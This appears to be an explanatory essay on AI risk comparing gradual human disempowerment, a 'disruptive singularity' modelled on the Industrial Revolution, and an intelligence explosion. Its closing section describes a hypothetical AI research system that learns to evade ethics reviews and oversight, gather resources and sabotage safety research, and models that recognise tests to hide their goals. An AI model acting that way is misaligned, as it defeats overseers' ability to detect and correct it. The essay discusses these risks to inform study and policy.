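Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without AI systems plotting to seize power. In their account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate. If AI did all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted.

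Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers can be less responsive to citizens because the government doesn't depend on their taxes. One remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect living standards, but citizens would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them. In a milder outcome, people stay rich but lose most of their influence. In a worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

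This would be an existential catastrophe, but neither account captures it well. It could happen even if governments and companies adapted quickly to whatever competition rewarded, and even if AI never improved itself. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes wouldn't be enough to prevent it, since the owners would still be competing to replace people. The pacing problem does contribute, because employers face taxes and safety rules when they hire people and few such costs when they use AI. But the process could continue even if lawmakers removed that difference.

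Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios have people drifting towards disaster without organising against it. People act on what they believe about a technology, so alarm about AI could lead to political movements that change its course. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and revolutions and argue that AI would weaken them all. But the timing of public alarm matters, because resistance is most likely to succeed while companies and governments still need people, so it may fail if people become alarmed only after losing their jobs.

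Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social break that people bring about because they expect a technological one. Depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. In the same way, fear of an intelligence explosion might lead to conflict even if the explosion never came.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much of the economy and how many major decisions AI controls. They also suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may be outcompeted by those that don't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

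### What people failed to manage in the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was a break in the rate of change, and it had a feedback loop. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper, and cheaper coal made it worthwhile to run more engines. But people designed every improvement, so it wasn't an intelligence explosion.

In Britain, the worst failures were in the new cities and factories. Manchester's population roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and sewers and clean water came far too late. By one estimate, life expectancy at birth in the large provincial cities was about 29 years in the 1830s, compared with about 40 nationally. Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Parliament didn't create a professional factory inspectorate until 1833. The economic historian Robert Allen finds that output per worker rose by 46 per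 cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent.

The harm reached well beyond Britain. The mills bought much of their cotton from American plantations that used slave labour. Burning coal also began to warm the climate, and governments didn't agree on a UN climate treaty until 1992.

The Industrial Revolution meets the first half of the working definition, because technology clearly changed faster than institutions could adapt. It meets the second half less clearly. A great many people suffered or died early, but the population kept growing, and wages and health eventually improved. No technology of the time could have killed a large part of humanity within months, so Parliament was still able to correct some of its mistakes even though it took sixty years to send inspectors.

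Workers also had bargaining power, because factory owners couldn't run the mills without them. Kulveit and colleagues note that earlier machines either made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, which left other work for people. If AI could do nearly everything, workers would lose the power that helped them win reforms in the nineteenth century. Owning property might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landed aristocrats, who started from a strong position but lost power to industrial entrepreneurs.

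### The two accounts compared

| | Disruptive singularity | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| What accelerates | Technology, in many fields or in one very dangerous one | AI research |
| Mechanism | Any cause of rapid change, combined with slow institutions | AI improves AI, and each gain speeds up the next |
| Threshold | Dangerous capabilities arrive before society can govern them, and catastrophe becomes much more likely | AI progress keeps accelerating without more human researchers |
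| What would refute it | Institutions keep up as change accelerates, or their delays don't raise the risk | AI takes over AI research, and progress then levels off or slows |
| Source of danger | Misuse, accidents and conflict that nobody is ready for | Misaligned AI, or a small group with unchecked power |
| Remedies | Stronger institutions, better defences, slower deployment | Limits on automated AI research, reliable alignment |

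A disruptive singularity could have a wider range of causes than an intelligence explosion, including biotechnology, ordinary AI and combinations of technologies. It covers fewer outcomes, because it always involves a much higher chance of catastrophe, whereas an intelligence explosion might go well.

A disruptive singularity and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other. Engineered pandemics could cause a disruptive singularity without an intelligence explosion, and a society that governed an intelligence explosion well would avoid a disruptive singularity. Change could also be extremely fast without a software feedback loop. A post introducing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade in that case, even if growth in computing power also stopped.

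An intelligence explosion could still cause a disruptive singularity, because it would bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave institutions less time to respond. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 40 per cent, and the chance of a disruptive singularity is 70 per cent with an explosion and 20 per cent without one. The overall chance of a disruptive singularity is then 40 per cent. Proof that an explosion was impossible would lower it to 20 per cent.

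The intelligence explosion is easier to test than the disruptive singularity because it concerns a single kind of research. Researchers can estimate r now, though roughly, and can watch whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does the work. To test for a disruptive singularity, they would have to measure how fast institutions can adapt and how much their delays raise the chance of catastrophe. A decade without a catastrophe would prove little, because even if the chance of one were 20 per cent, the world would escape it four times out of five. Secrecy narrows the difference, however, since few people can observe progress inside AI companies, while delays in passing laws are public.

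### Why slowing down may not be enough

Misaligned AI would be dangerous even if progress were slow. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that tells an AI system to improve AI research. Ethics reviews and human objections get in the system's way, and training rewards it whenever it gets around them unnoticed. It learns to evade oversight and gather resources, and it might eventually sabotage safety research. This could happen over ten years or ten weeks. Stix and colleagues therefore describe automated AI research as amplifying misalignment, which has its own causes.

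Extra time helps only if developers can use it to find the fault. Suppose each independent test has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a model's hidden goals. Five tests would expose them about 41 per cent of the time, and twenty tests about 88 per cent. But if the model can recognise a test and behave well throughout, running more tests won't help, and developers need a better method.

Slower deployment could make an intelligence explosion harder to control. A rule that delays a model's public release gives banks and hospitals time to prepare, but the company might keep using the model for research. By the release date, the company could have a much stronger model that outsiders knew nothing about. To prevent this, the rules have to cover internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts and found that regulators could usually interpret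 "deploy" to include internal use.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One proposed limit, from a declaration by AI scientists in Beijing, would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. This rule would do little good if a hurried manager approved every round of copying or improvement.

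Almost all of them favoured more transparency. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies tell selected government agencies about the abilities and safeguards of new models before using them internally. Officials could then see whether AI research was accelerating and start preparing defences before anyone outside the company could use the new capabilities. This would not stop gradual disempowerment, though, because people can lose influence to AI systems whose abilities and safeguards are public knowledge.
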